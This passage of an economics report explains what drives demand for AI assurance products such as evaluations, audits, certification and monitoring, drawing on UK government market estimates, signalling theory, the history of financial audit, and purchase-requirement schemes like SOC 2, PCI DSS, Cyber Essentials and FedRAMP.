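# What creates commercial markets for AI safety and assurance products

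## What is sold, who buys it and how large the market is

AI safety and assurance products are goods and services that firms sell to test, monitor, certify or insure artificial intelligence systems. Assurance, more narrowly, is evidence about a system or an organisation that one party produces for another to rely on. The practice comes from accounting, where an outside firm examines a company's books so that lenders and shareholders need not take the company's word for them. Cyber security and quality management adopted it later, and AI assurance is still young. In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, found that the market was fragmented and at an early stage. In March 2026 the non-profit Partnership on AI still judged, in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, that demand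 for independent assurance falls short of its value. Firms' reasons for paying depend a good deal on the product.

### The products

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming is a type of evaluation in which testers try to make the system misbehave. British police bought an evaluation for their rollout of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports that the police hired the National Physical Laboratory to test accuracy and bias, and that the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

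Monitors and filters work on a system while people are using it. Fiddler, one of the sellers CDEI listed in 2021, offered a platform that tracks a model's performance and alerts the customer when the model needs retraining. A filter can also block output, such as a chatbot's answer that contains someone's card number, before it reaches the user.

Governance software manages paperwork and risk assessments, such as records of which AI systems a company runs and what could go wrong with each. Holistic AI, another firm on the 2021 list, sold a platform that automates risk assessment for bias, privacy, explainability and robustness.

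An audit is a structured check against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. The British Standards Institution sells an audit of a system's algorithms, models and datasets, in which its auditors follow an international standard for measuring bias. Certification adds a third party's statement that something meets a published standard. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, not whether any particular model is safe. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the national accreditation service was still piloting its checks on the firms that certify against that standard.

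One product is insurance tied to testing, where the insurer uses test results to decide whether to cover an AI system's failures and at what price. For example, the maker of AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, pairs it with insurance. Much of what is sold is advice. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) found two main groups of products: technical tools for assessing systems, and consulting, training and procedural help for companies still working out what to assess.

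### Two reasons to pay

Some of these products are safety tools, which pay for themselves by reducing the buyer's own losses. If a filter costs £50,000 a year and prevents £200,000 of refunds, lawsuits and repair work, the firm should buy it even if no customer ever hears of it. Assurance products are valuable because they change what someone outside the firm believes or does, such as by persuading a customer to sign, an investor to stay or a regulator to close a file. Even a certificate based on careful work has no value as assurance if nobody outside the firm sees it.

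A red-team report can serve as a safety tool or as assurance. Suppose a software company hires testers to attack its customer-service chatbot and fixes what it can of the problems they find. It has bought a safety tool, and it should want the testers to find many problems. Six months later, a bank considering the chatbot asks for proof of testing, and the company sends the same report. The report now serves as assurance, but rather weak assurance, because the bank did not set the scope and cannot tell whether the company commissioned three reports and sent the most favourable. The testers may also have attacked a version the company no longer sells. If the company expects more such requests, it will order its next report from an assessor whose name customers recognise, and it will hope for few findings. A workable test for telling the two products apart is whether the buyer would still pay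 if no outsider ever saw the result. If so, it is buying a safety tool.

Some purchases serve both safety and assurance. An insurer might require a filter before it offers cover. The filter is a safety tool because it blocks bad outputs, while the log proving that it was running is assurance for the insurer. The police evaluation also served both purposes. Accuracy tests help a force avoid wrongful stops, but police work must also stand up in court, and the people Karner and colleagues interviewed feared miscarriages of justice and a lasting loss of public trust.

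There is little evidence on which motive dominates, and it is mixed. CDEI expected that in most industries the main reason to buy would be confidence that systems work as intended, which is the safety-tool motive. Three years later, DSIT found that most users of assurance were trying to limit risks to their reputation. A firm can protect its reputation by having fewer failures or by looking more careful than it is, so this motive is hard to classify. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also stressed what outsiders think. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, it said that a company may adopt assurance to protect its reputation and win customers' trust, and that doing so can signal to investors that it has reduced the risk of costly failures.

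### Who pays and who relies

Accountants describe an assurance engagement as a relationship among three parties, and CDEI applied this framework to AI. The parties are a firm, an assessor who examines its system or claims, and a user who relies on the assessor's conclusion. To explain a purchase, we also need to know who pays. The table shows the usual arrangement for each product, though contracts vary.

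| Product | Who pays | Who relies on the result | Different firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for internal repair | Developer or user of the system | The same firm | No |
| Monitor or filter | Firm running the system | The same firm | No |
| Governance software | Firm running the system | The same firm; sometimes its regulator | Mostly no |
| Test ordered before a purchase | Prospective customer | The same customer | No, but the assessed firm is a separate company |
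| Audit for outsiders | Assessed firm | Customers, investors, regulators | Yes |
| Certification | Assessed firm | Customers | Yes |
| Test for insurance | Usually the firm seeking cover | Insurer | Yes |

When the payer also relies on the result, it buys the product as it would any other business software, if the product saves more than it costs. When someone else relies on the result, the payer needs some reason to care what that party thinks. Tests that a customer orders before a purchase are also difficult because the assessed firm has to give an outsider access. DSIT found that firms often withhold information an assessor needs because they worry about commercial secrets or do not know what they should share.

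Assurance is meant to solve what economists call information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows more than the other about the quality of what is for sale. In *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, Resaro, a company that sells such assessments, says that buyers of AI have no reliable independent way to know whether a system will perform as promised, and that vendors of good systems cannot credibly distinguish themselves from vendors of weak ones.

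Makers of careful AI systems can have a reason to pay for certification when buyers cannot tell their systems from careless ones. Suppose a careful system is worth £100 to a buyer, a careless one is worth £40, and half the systems on sale are of each kind. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, £70. If the careful system costs £80 to make, its maker loses money on every sale and leaves the market. A certificate that buyers believed would let the maker charge £100, so it would be worth up to £20 a sale to that maker. It would have this value only if makers of careless systems could not get the same certificate.

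An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the deal. A passer-by whom a camera wrongly matches to a watchlist is harmed, but had no part in buying the software. A buyer that counts only its own losses will test the software less than the passer-by would like. Outsiders can also benefit. The consultancy Frontier Economics, in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, lists "positive externalities" among four barriers to the market, alongside information asymmetries, uncertainty about AI and failures of coordination. A plausible example is a firm whose well-tested product raises confidence in AI generally, which helps rivals that paid for no tests. An information asymmetry gives at least one party to the deal something to gain by paying for proof. An externality alone does not, so nobody pays to prevent the harm unless something makes the buyer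 answer for it.

### What counts as a commercial market

A commercial market exists when unrelated buyers repeatedly purchase a product at prices that cover the seller's costs. Much assurance work is done without such a market. A grant shows only that a funder wanted the work done. DSIT spent over £500,000 on four teams developing audits for bias. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, partly because it considered the market incentives to invest in them weak. Free pilots and academic studies funded from elsewhere do not show what a customer would pay. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* counts both fee-charging firms and independent researchers as assurance providers, which is reasonable for describing who does the work but would overstate sales.

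In-house work is the largest omission from any record of purchases. Karner and colleagues, drawing on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, found that UK intelligence organisations adopted AI early, when few outside assessors existed, and built their own teams. Those teams still do most of the work and buy external tools only for specialised tasks. Sophisticated users of AI may therefore buy little assurance, because they can do the work themselves. One agency, GCHQ, gives away Bailo, its software for storing and reviewing AI models. The armed forces have fewer skilled people, and several interviewees called outside providers "critical" there. Police bodies also buy testing from outside, but because their work is sensitive, they tend to return to the same few vetted companies.

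DSIT found that private demand was strongest in sectors where checking was already routine, with specialised assurance firms drawing their customers mainly from financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. This is consistent with its survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, in which 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with compliance audits, but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red-teaming. Familiarity with a service does not, however, show that a business will buy it. AI developers were important customers and also the largest group of suppliers, which DSIT attributed partly to their access to the models.

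### The British count

Frontier Economics produced the most detailed public estimate of the size of a national market, for the British government. Contracts Finder (2023), the official register of public contracts, lists the price as £159,725 for work between November 2023 and March 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the results in November 2024. They show 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what a firm produces minus the goods and services it buys in, so it is smaller than revenue and does not measure what customers spent.

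Frontier's total covers four types of supplier: 84 specialised assurance companies, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that sell assurance among other things, and 33 "in-house adopters". The specialists account for £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the value. DSIT left out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not sell commercial services, yet it kept the in-house adopters, which seems inconsistent. Developers and in-house adopters together make up almost half the firms, and it is hard to know how much of their assurance work was bought by unrelated customers. DSIT later described third-party assessors as a relatively small part of the market.

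Frontier Economics describes the £1.01 billion as the contribution of assurance *activities*, which suggests that it tried to credit a diversified firm with only part of its output. The main government report gives totals by supplier type and leaves the economic assessment to an annex. Some of the results are imprecise, such as the share of suppliers based in London, which is somewhere between 47% and 69%. For an earlier study of data assurance, *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?*, Frontier and a partner firm crawled the web to see how over two million British businesses described their own services. The AI figures may not rest on the same method, but any count based on firms' own descriptions risks including firms that sell very little of the service they advertise.

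DSIT compared its 84 specialists with the 17 that a government study had found in 2023 and concluded that the market had grown significantly. Some of that rise is surely real, but some may come from a study devoted to assurance finding firms that a survey of the whole AI sector had missed. The 2025 roadmap gives two figures from the same 2024 analysis without reconciling them: 524 companies in its foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in its introduction.

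### From £6.53 billion to £18.8 billion

The projections changed much more than the evidence did. For the lower projection, Frontier assumed that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, reaching £6.53 billion by 2035 even if many of the existing barriers remained. That is roughly 18.5% a year from a 2024 base. Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, wrote in his foreword that the market could pass this figure "if action is taken", presenting growth that Frontier had expected from the existing trend as a result of policy.

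In September 2025 DSIT put the 2035 market at over £18.8 billion "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". The starting point was still £1.01 billion, so the implied growth rate rises to about 30% a year. DSIT's roadmap contains no calculation for the new figure, but the condition suggests that it assumes wider AI adoption rather than a larger existing market. The department had already called assurance a derivative product, one that sells more as more firms use AI. It is also unclear whether £18.8 billion is a minimum or a maximum. The roadmap gives "over" £18.8 billion, while Clark (2025), the minister who signed its foreword, told Parliament on the same day that the market could be worth "as much as" that.

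Perspective Economics' *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the gross value added of the entire UK AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024. The optimistic projection for the assurance market alone is £18.8 billion. Such growth is possible, since the sector's gross value added had doubled in twelve months, but the projection is too uncertain to be a good basis for a business plan.

Estimates of the market's size depend even more on how it is defined than on growth rates. Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) drew on a forecast of $276 billion worldwide by 2030 and a possible £18 billion a year for Britain, for a category covering the safety, security and reliability of AI products. New Market Pitch's *What is the real market size of the AI governance market?* collects commercial estimates of $177 million and $228 million for global spending on AI governance software and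 related services in 2024. These are rough figures from a weak source, but Frontier's estimate for Britain alone, about $1.3 billion, is more than five times the higher one.

None of these totals separates safety tools from assurance, so they don't show how much firms spend on preventing their own failures and how much on reassuring others. Filters and monitors are especially hard to classify. In November 2024 the same department commissioned Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*, which uses its own classification and an experimental method of searching the web for suppliers. A firm that sells a filter against malicious prompts could appear in that study, in Frontier's count, or in both.

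## Paying for assurance without being required to

Some firms pay an outside assessor when no law or customer requires it. The usual explanation is that passing the assessment is a signal, a costly step from which outsiders can infer something they cannot see. Buyers pay less for quality they cannot check, so a good seller gains by paying for an assessment that buyers trust. Once some sellers have passed, buyers also begin to think worse of those that have not.

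### Why a good seller would pay

The economist George Akerlof set out the first half of this argument in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), using second-hand cars, where a lemon is a bad one. Like the maker of the careful AI system in the earlier example, who could get only £70 for something worth £100, owners of good cars can't get what their cars are worth. They therefore withdraw them from sale, and the average quality of the cars left on the market falls.

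Certificates can reverse this. Suppose four vendors sell systems worth £100, £80, £60 and £40, and buyers who cannot tell them apart pay the average, £70. An assessor then offers to certify each system's value for £12 a sale. The best vendor accepts, because it keeps £88. Buyers can now work out that the other three average £60, so the second vendor also buys a certificate and keeps £68. The last two average £50. The third vendor would keep only £48 with a certificate, so it goes without one and sells for £50, which is £20 less than before, although its product has not changed. A cheaper certificate would draw it in too. All this assumes that buyers know certificates exist, believe them and notice when a vendor has none.

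A second account concerns what happens after the deal. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling considered managers who run a company with other people's money and can waste some of it. Investors who expect waste pay less for the shares, so the founder bears the cost when selling them. If investors expect a manager to waste £10 of every £100, they will pay £90. An audit that costs £3 and cuts the expected waste to £2 lets the founder raise £98 and keep £95, so the founder has a reason to pay for it. Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman later argued that audits arose from such private bargains. According to *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021), their evidence starts with the English merchant guilds of the 11th century. This account fits AI services fairly well, because a vendor can change its model or cut back on testing after the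 customer has signed.

### What a check has to earn

A check is worth buying if the extra profit it brings a vendor exceeds its cost, or N·m·Δp > c. Here N is the number of deals the vendor competes for in a year, m is the margin on each deal it wins, Δp is the increase in its chance of winning each deal, and c is the cost of the check.

A hypothetical vendor earns a margin of $30,000 on each deal it wins, and a $50,000 certificate would raise its win rate by 6 percentage points. The certificate is worth $1,800 for each deal the vendor competes for, so it breaks even at 28 deals. If the vendor competes for 40 deals a year, the certificate brings in $72,000, a gain of $22,000 after its cost. If it competes for 20, the certificate brings in $36,000 and the vendor loses $14,000. A vendor with fewer deals may be just as careful, so when the cost of a check is mostly fixed, buyers who treat a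 missing certificate as a sign of carelessness will often be penalising firms for their size.

A check that is also useful as a safety tool doesn't have to bring in as many sales to be worth buying. If the same testing saves the smaller vendor $15,000 in refunds and repairs, the total benefit is $51,000, which should be just enough to justify the purchase. Neither the added sales nor the savings would cover the cost alone.

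The 6 points are the difference in win rate between a vendor with a certificate and the same vendor without one. That gain may disappear if all its rivals get certified too, but each vendor would have to keep paying because it would lose deals if it stopped. Vendors as a group would then have gained nothing, although their customers might be choosing better products.

Δp is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, since vendors seldom learn exactly why they lost a deal. Financial audit offers better evidence because lenders and rating agencies quantify their opinions of a firm.

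### American companies before compulsory audit

The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies traded on American stock exchanges to be audited. Bourveau and colleagues used software to find auditors' statements in the annual reports of 1,528 public companies. Fewer than 30% of companies hired an auditor in 1900, but about 80% did in 1933. The researchers estimate that the mandate added at most 8 percentage points to the share of companies audited. Their sample is much broader than George Benston's, published in 1969, which covered 333 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926 and 508 in 1934.

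Not all of this demand was voluntary. The New York exchange, where 56% of the companies traded, had been asking companies that listed there to commit to annual audits since April 1932, and federal examiners had inspected railways since 1906. The sample also leaves out companies that published no annual report, which were probably less likely to have an auditor. But most of the rise came before the exchange's request, so the evidence fits the signalling argument fairly well. The rise also took more than thirty years, which is a long time for anyone who hopes that voluntary demand will make assurance as common in AI.

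The companies that never adopted audits were larger, more profitable and more likely to pay dividends than the others, and investors traded their shares less. Bourveau and colleagues suggest that these companies served investors who wanted income, whereas audited companies served investors who wanted to trade. An investor who plans to sell a share soon has to worry about what the next buyer will believe. Voluntary demand for audits therefore seems to depend on which outsiders a company needs to persuade, and company size is a poor predictor of it.

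Forcing the remaining companies to hire auditors did not significantly change their market value or the ease of trading their shares relative to companies that had chosen audits earlier. We would expect this if most of the firms that stood to gain from an audit had already bought one. The mandate could also have raised trust in the whole market, which would have helped both groups equally and left no difference to measure. Bourveau and colleagues find that explanation less plausible, partly because they saw similar trends among companies traded off the exchanges, where the mandate did not apply.

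### Private firms that can choose

Most private American companies have no duty to be audited, so researchers can compare those that pay for an audit with those that don't. In *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, Minnis (2010) used a large commercial database in which about three-quarters of the firms had no audit. He estimated that audited firms paid 0.64 percentage points less interest, or $6,400 a year on a $1 million loan. Firms that choose audits may differ in other ways, so he modelled the choice and the interest rate together, using differences in state regulation that affect the audit market but should not affect lending directly.

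Minnis also found that audits had value beyond signalling confidence. Lenders gave audited figures more weight when setting interest rates, and audited profits better predicted the next year's cash flow. The improvement in prediction and the saving in interest were both greatest for smaller firms, which tend to have less in-house accounting expertise.

The estimate is open to doubt. Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, reviewed a later version of the study in which the saving was 0.69 points. He reported that conference participants had questioned the use of state regulation, and pointed out that the data left out loan terms and facts about the owner that lenders consider. Banks can also learn about a borrower from tax returns, credit scores and years of dealing with it. Among the other studies he reviewed, one found lower rates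 for audited Korean firms, while another found no link between audits and rates in a representative sample of 1,481 private American firms.

Newer evidence points the other way. *Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (Ichev, Koren and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,420 small private firms that did not have to be audited between 2006 and 2022. Those that chose an audit paid about 1.7 percentage points *more* interest, whether or not they used one of the four largest accounting firms. Their earnings were also less informative about future performance, the opposite of what Minnis found. Ichev and colleagues conclude that risky firms buy audits to get loans they might otherwise be refused, and pay a higher rate because they are risky.

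If that is right, an audit can be worth buying even for a firm that pays more to borrow than an unaudited firm does, because without the audit it might get no loan. In the formula, the gain comes through Δp, the chance of getting the deal. But an audit that mostly risky firms buy is a poor signal of quality, because an outsider who knew only that a firm had bought one could reasonably conclude that its bank was worried.

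Britain offers a cleaner test of signalling, because in 2004 it let many private companies drop a previously compulsory audit. Lennox and Pittman's *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* examined what happened to the companies' credit ratings. Of 5,139 companies, 3,440 (67%) kept the audit in the first year and 1,699 dropped it, according to ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, Lennox's summary of the research for accountants in Singapore.

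Companies that kept the audit gave outsiders the same assurance as before, yet their ratings improved, even after adjusting for changes in size and performance. This was probably because rating agencies could now see which companies wanted an audit, which the old rule had hidden. Ratings fell for companies that opted out, as the signalling argument implies, but losing the audit itself would also have lowered them.

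Even so, a third of the companies left at once, and those that left had been paying an average of only £4,270 a year. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (2013), another British study, found a further drift away from audit over time. If looking bad did companies great harm, we would expect them to come back. Many might not, because the audit fee could exceed what they would save in interest. The companies that kept the audit had paid £5,680 on average. If the American saving of 0.64 percentage points applied to them, a company would have to borrow roughly £890,000 before the lower interest covered that fee. The same British study found that companies were more likely to choose an audit if they were riskier, wanted to raise capital or had a wider gap between the interests of owners and managers.

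These studies support voluntary assurance most strongly where a lender or investor reads the result and can reward the firm for it. They give much less reason to expect every good firm to buy it.

### Weak demand for AI assurance

AI firms buy some assurance to protect their reputations. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, interviewed assurance providers for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), and many said that reputation was the main reason customers came to them. They had also noticed that foreign rules, such as the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias in AI, were becoming a more important reason. These are providers' impressions of their customers, and providers benefit when regulators take an interest.

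Participants in CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022) strongly believed that assurance gives a firm "a competitive edge" by building customers' trust. But when CDEI asked respondents for the most pressing barriers in their sector, lack of demand was a high priority in recruitment and in connected and automated vehicles, and a medium priority in finance.

The position had not changed much by 2026. Partnership on AI concluded that demand for independent assurance comes from regulation, liability or market expectations, and that it would grow as people came to appreciate the risks of AI and as assurers improved. Jacob Pratt, who works there, reported in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that 52% of those attending a workshop it co-hosted in Glasgow that March named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Asked what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents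 chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, through registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. The poll does not measure what firms buy, and some attendees would profit from a legal requirement. Their view that demand is low is more persuasive, because people who sell a service usually prefer to say that it is popular.

Pratt gives four reasons for the low demand: unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of what independent assurance offers, fear of exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks of new systems. The last undermines an early step in the signalling argument. Akerlof's buyer cannot tell which cars are lemons but knows that lemons are common, so offers less for any car. A buyer who has never thought about how a chatbot might fail has no reason to offer less, so a careful vendor does not need assurance to get the full price.

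There is good evidence that many buyers are in this position. CDEI found that recruitment firms often bought AI tools assuming the supplier had done the necessary checks. DSIT found limited awareness of AI's risks among the public and firms that use it, and concluded that consumers' purchases do not show businesses which risks matter. If only a third of the invented vendor's buyers care about a certificate, the average rise in its win rate falls from 6 points to 2, and the certificate brings in $24,000 over 40 deals instead of $72,000.

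The seller may not know much more about an AI system's risks than the buyer does. Providers told the regulators that some clients, and the companies supplying those clients' AI, were unaware of the risks in their models. A vendor that knows its system is good can expect to pass a test, but one that doesn't know would be paying $50,000 for a result that could be bad and that its customers might see. Providers also said that some firms put getting a product to market ahead of reviewing it. To get the access they needed, some assessors placed their own staff in the client's team or had the client add a right of access to its contract with the developer.

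### Checks that buyers cannot judge

Frontier Economics named information asymmetries as one of its four barriers to the British market. In the signalling argument, an information asymmetry is the reason to buy assurance, because doubt about an AI system makes a check on it valuable. The asymmetry becomes a barrier when it concerns the check itself, because buyers ignore a check they doubt.

A credence good is one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. An audit is plausibly one, since a clean report may mean that the company is sound or that the auditor missed something. Before 1934, American companies dealt with this uncertainty by choosing auditors with visible signs of quality. They favoured audit firms that had many clients and did not depend heavily on any of them, and firms that specialised in the company's industry.

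AI has few such signs so far. In 2025 DSIT found that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but that their quality was hard to judge and none came from an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service. It also cited a World Privacy Forum review suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, interviewed organisations that use AI. Its paper *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that they need independent assurance but have no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. Imperial College London found that confusion over what was on offer held back demand even in defence and security.

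Where a vendor's customers are businesses, the most serious obstacle is probably that they cannot tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Even a vendor that has done everything else right can get no credit for paying for a thorough test, so it learns to buy a superficial one next time.

Coordination failure, another of the four barriers, makes the problem worse. CDEI found that providers used different metrics and measurement methods, which made it hard for firms to choose among them. Suppose five certificates are on sale and each customer recognises only one. A vendor that buys one certificate will impress about a fifth of its customers, and buying all five would cost too much. Everyone might be better off with a single certificate, but no vendor can make that happen alone, and customers have little reason to ask for a certificate that few vendors hold.

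Uncertainty about regulation is a third barrier. Firms told CDEI that they hesitated to invest in techniques or standards that might prove irrelevant to future regulation or incompatible with it. Two years later, only 44% of the business leaders in DSIT's survey felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Waiting is reasonable for each vendor, but while they all wait, no certificate becomes familiar enough to be worth having.

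### Results that expire

A test of an AI system describes one version of it, so when the vendor changes the underlying model, the customer has to decide how much the old result still applies. A financial audit differs because it covers a fixed period, usually a year, and the accounts for that year do not change afterwards.

Suppose the invented vendor with 40 deals a year updates its model every four months, and customers accept only a test of the current version. The vendor would need three tests a year, which would cost $150,000 and still bring in only $72,000. It would need 84 deals a year to break even. If each repeat test cost $10,000 instead of $50,000, the total would fall to $70,000 and the vendor would make $2,000. For products that change often, the price of repeating a test may matter more than the price of the first one.

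Formal certification can be particularly slow. DSIT cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms didn't take part because of the cost. At that speed, the hypothetical vendor would have replaced the tested version before its certificate arrived. Firms can avoid this problem by certifying the organisation instead of the model, as SOC 2 reports do for a service company's controls. Such a certificate lasts longer, but customers learn less from it about how the current model behaves.

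Continuous monitoring would address the problem more directly, but firms rarely ask for it. Assurance providers at the Glasgow summit said that they did most of their work before a system went into use and that clients requested monitoring afterwards less than any other service. Pratt considers monitoring essential to any credible assurance. The low demand makes sense if firms buy assurance mainly to win a sale, because the customer has already signed by the time monitoring starts. The low demand may also exaggerate how much firms neglect monitoring, since a firm that runs its own monitoring software doesn't need to ask an assurance provider for it.

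### Harm to people outside the deal

The remaining barrier, positive externalities, would exist even if every buyer were well informed and every certificate reliable. Firms buy too little assurance when outsiders get some of the benefit for free. ISCA compares the case for compulsory audit to the case for street lighting. A bank or future shareholder can use a company's audited accounts without paying the auditor, just as a passer-by can use a street lamp without paying for it.

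American companies bought audits in large numbers despite this problem, so it does not always prevent a market. Lenders and investors who relied on the audits could charge less interest or pay more for shares, so the companies that paid for the audits received part of the benefit.

People harmed by an AI system often have nothing comparable to offer. When software that screens job applications wrongly rejects qualified people, the employer still sees a shortlist of good candidates and may never learn whom it missed. The rejected applicants would benefit from a bias audit, but they are not the vendor's customers and usually cannot tell that the software was at fault. CDEI found little internal or external demand for assurance in recruitment, even though it considered some of the uses high-risk. Harm to outsiders cannot fully explain this, because CDEI's respondents ranked lack of demand just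 as high for automated vehicles, where a failure can kill the customer. But in recruitment, better information for buyers would not be enough. An employer could understand the bias audit perfectly and still decline to pay for it, because a wrong rejection mostly hurts the applicant.

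## Customers that require proof before they buy

A purchase requirement is a condition that a customer sets before it will buy, such as a certificate from the supplier. The customer decides what evidence it needs, whereas a vendor that pays for assurance as a signal picks its own evidence and hopes that customers notice. A vendor that doesn't meet the requirement loses the sale, but it breaks no law and can still sell to others. That option is of little use to a firm that makes parts for only one model of fighter jet, because it has few other customers to sell to.

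### Why one buyer can be enough

A $50,000 certificate raised the hypothetical vendor's win rate by 6 percentage points across 40 deals a year, each with a margin of $30,000. The gain is much larger when a customer insists on a certificate, because the vendor has no chance of winning the deal without one. If its chance with one is 20%, the certificate is worth $6,000 for each such deal and pays for itself once nine of the 40 customers insist. It would also pay for itself by keeping a single customer that brings in $60,000 a year and threatens to leave.

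Once a vendor has paid for a certificate to satisfy a large buyer, other customers can require it too without raising the vendor's costs or losing it as a bidder. The large buyer's choice also settles which certificate matters when several compete and each customer recognises a different one. The buyer's main suppliers may pass the requirement on to their own suppliers.

The buyer bears some of the cost through higher prices or fewer bids. A small firm buying software from a very large company usually can't set conditions.

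### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued the standard SAS 70 to save auditors from repeating each other's work. When a company hires another firm to run its payroll, its accounts depend on that firm's controls. Without a shared report, every client's auditor would need to examine the payroll firm separately. Under SAS 70, one auditor examined the firm and wrote a report that all the clients' auditors could use.

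Demand for audits of suppliers grew after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which required managers of American public companies to report on their companies' controls over financial reporting. They could hardly do that without knowing how their suppliers operated. The Act did not require a payroll firm to hire an auditor, but it gave the firm's customers a strong reason to insist on one. Part of the early demand for SOC 2 therefore came from a law that applied to the buyers, although SOC 2 is usually described as a product of the free market.

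Data centres and software companies soon advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although SAS 70 produced no certificate and dealt with financial reporting, not security. In 2011 the AICPA replaced it with separate reports. SOC 1 covers controls that affect a customer's accounts. SOC 2 covers security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A "type 1" report gives an accountant's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, while a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

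SOC 2 suited purchasing departments because a large company may have hundreds of software suppliers, and asking each for a report takes far less effort than sending an engineer to each one. As more vendors obtained reports, the request became routine in business software sales, and many startups now commission their first report because a big customer won't sign without it.

Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. A buyer that checks only whether a report exists won't notice whether the audit was rigorous.

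Buyers whose contracts simply say "SOC 2" also let the AICPA decide what that means. In October 2026, the AICPA opened a consultation on changing the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### How the card networks imposed a standard

The large payment-card networks agreed on a common security standard, PCI DSS, in December 2004, and five of them founded a council in 2006 to maintain it. A shop normally has a contract with the bank that processes its card payments rather than with Visa, and that bank has a contract with Visa. Visa holds the bank responsible for the shop's compliance, so the bank writes the standard into the shop's contract.

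The card networks had a good reason to make shops protect card numbers. When thieves steal the numbers from a shop, much of the loss falls on the banks that issued the cards, which makes it an externality for the shop. The networks could make shops pay to protect others because they had contracts, direct or indirect, with everyone involved, and few shops could afford to turn away customers who pay by card.

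The council trains and approves firms called Qualified Security Assessors, and the largest merchants usually hire one each year. Small shops mostly assess themselves with a questionnaire. The networks created a paid profession without government help by setting the rule and approving the assessors.

Publishing the card security standard did not get enough merchants to comply, so in December 2006 Visa offered banks $20 million in incentives and threatened to fine them up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not proved compliance. By the end of 2007, Visa reported that more than three-quarters of its largest American merchants complied. This figure counts merchants that passed an assessment, so it is better evidence of a market for assessments than of a fall in thefts.

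AI has no obvious equivalent of the card networks. In recruitment, for example, no comparable chain of contracts makes employers pay for wrongful rejections. A cloud company or app store might be able to impose a standard on the AI firms that depend on it, but it would need a reason to care about the harm.

### Two government schemes

Britain launched the Cyber Essentials certification scheme in 2014. It requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection, and prompt software updates. From October that year, the government required the certificate from suppliers bidding for central government contracts that involved sensitive or personal information. At the basic level, a firm answers a questionnaire, which a certification body reviews. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the firm's systems.

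By 2024 certifiers were issuing more than 30,000 Cyber Essentials certificates a year. That is a real but small market in a country with over five million businesses, most of which never bid for contracts that require one. The official impact evaluation, published that year, found that about two-thirds of certified organisations thought the scheme had made them more competitive. But these organisations had already paid for certification, and those that needed it for a contract would naturally value it. Still, some private buyers have adopted the scheme, which is easier when a certificate is cheap and simple. The wealth manager St James's Place, for instance, required its partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus.

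The American scheme for cloud services, FedRAMP, is far more demanding. The government set it up in 2011 so that many federal agencies could reuse a single security assessment of a cloud company. The company normally hires an accredited assessor, known as a 3PAO, to test its controls and report to the government. Under the traditional route, the company must also find an agency to sponsor it, and then officials must review the file.

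Adding assessors would not clear all of that queue, because a vendor can have a finished assessment and still lack a sponsor. After more than a decade, FedRAMP had authorised only a few hundred services. In 2025 the government began testing a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks and lets vendors apply without a sponsor. Both schemes created paid work for assessors, but FedRAMP's cost and delay could reasonably lead a small vendor to stay out of the federal market.

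### The Pentagon's missing assessors

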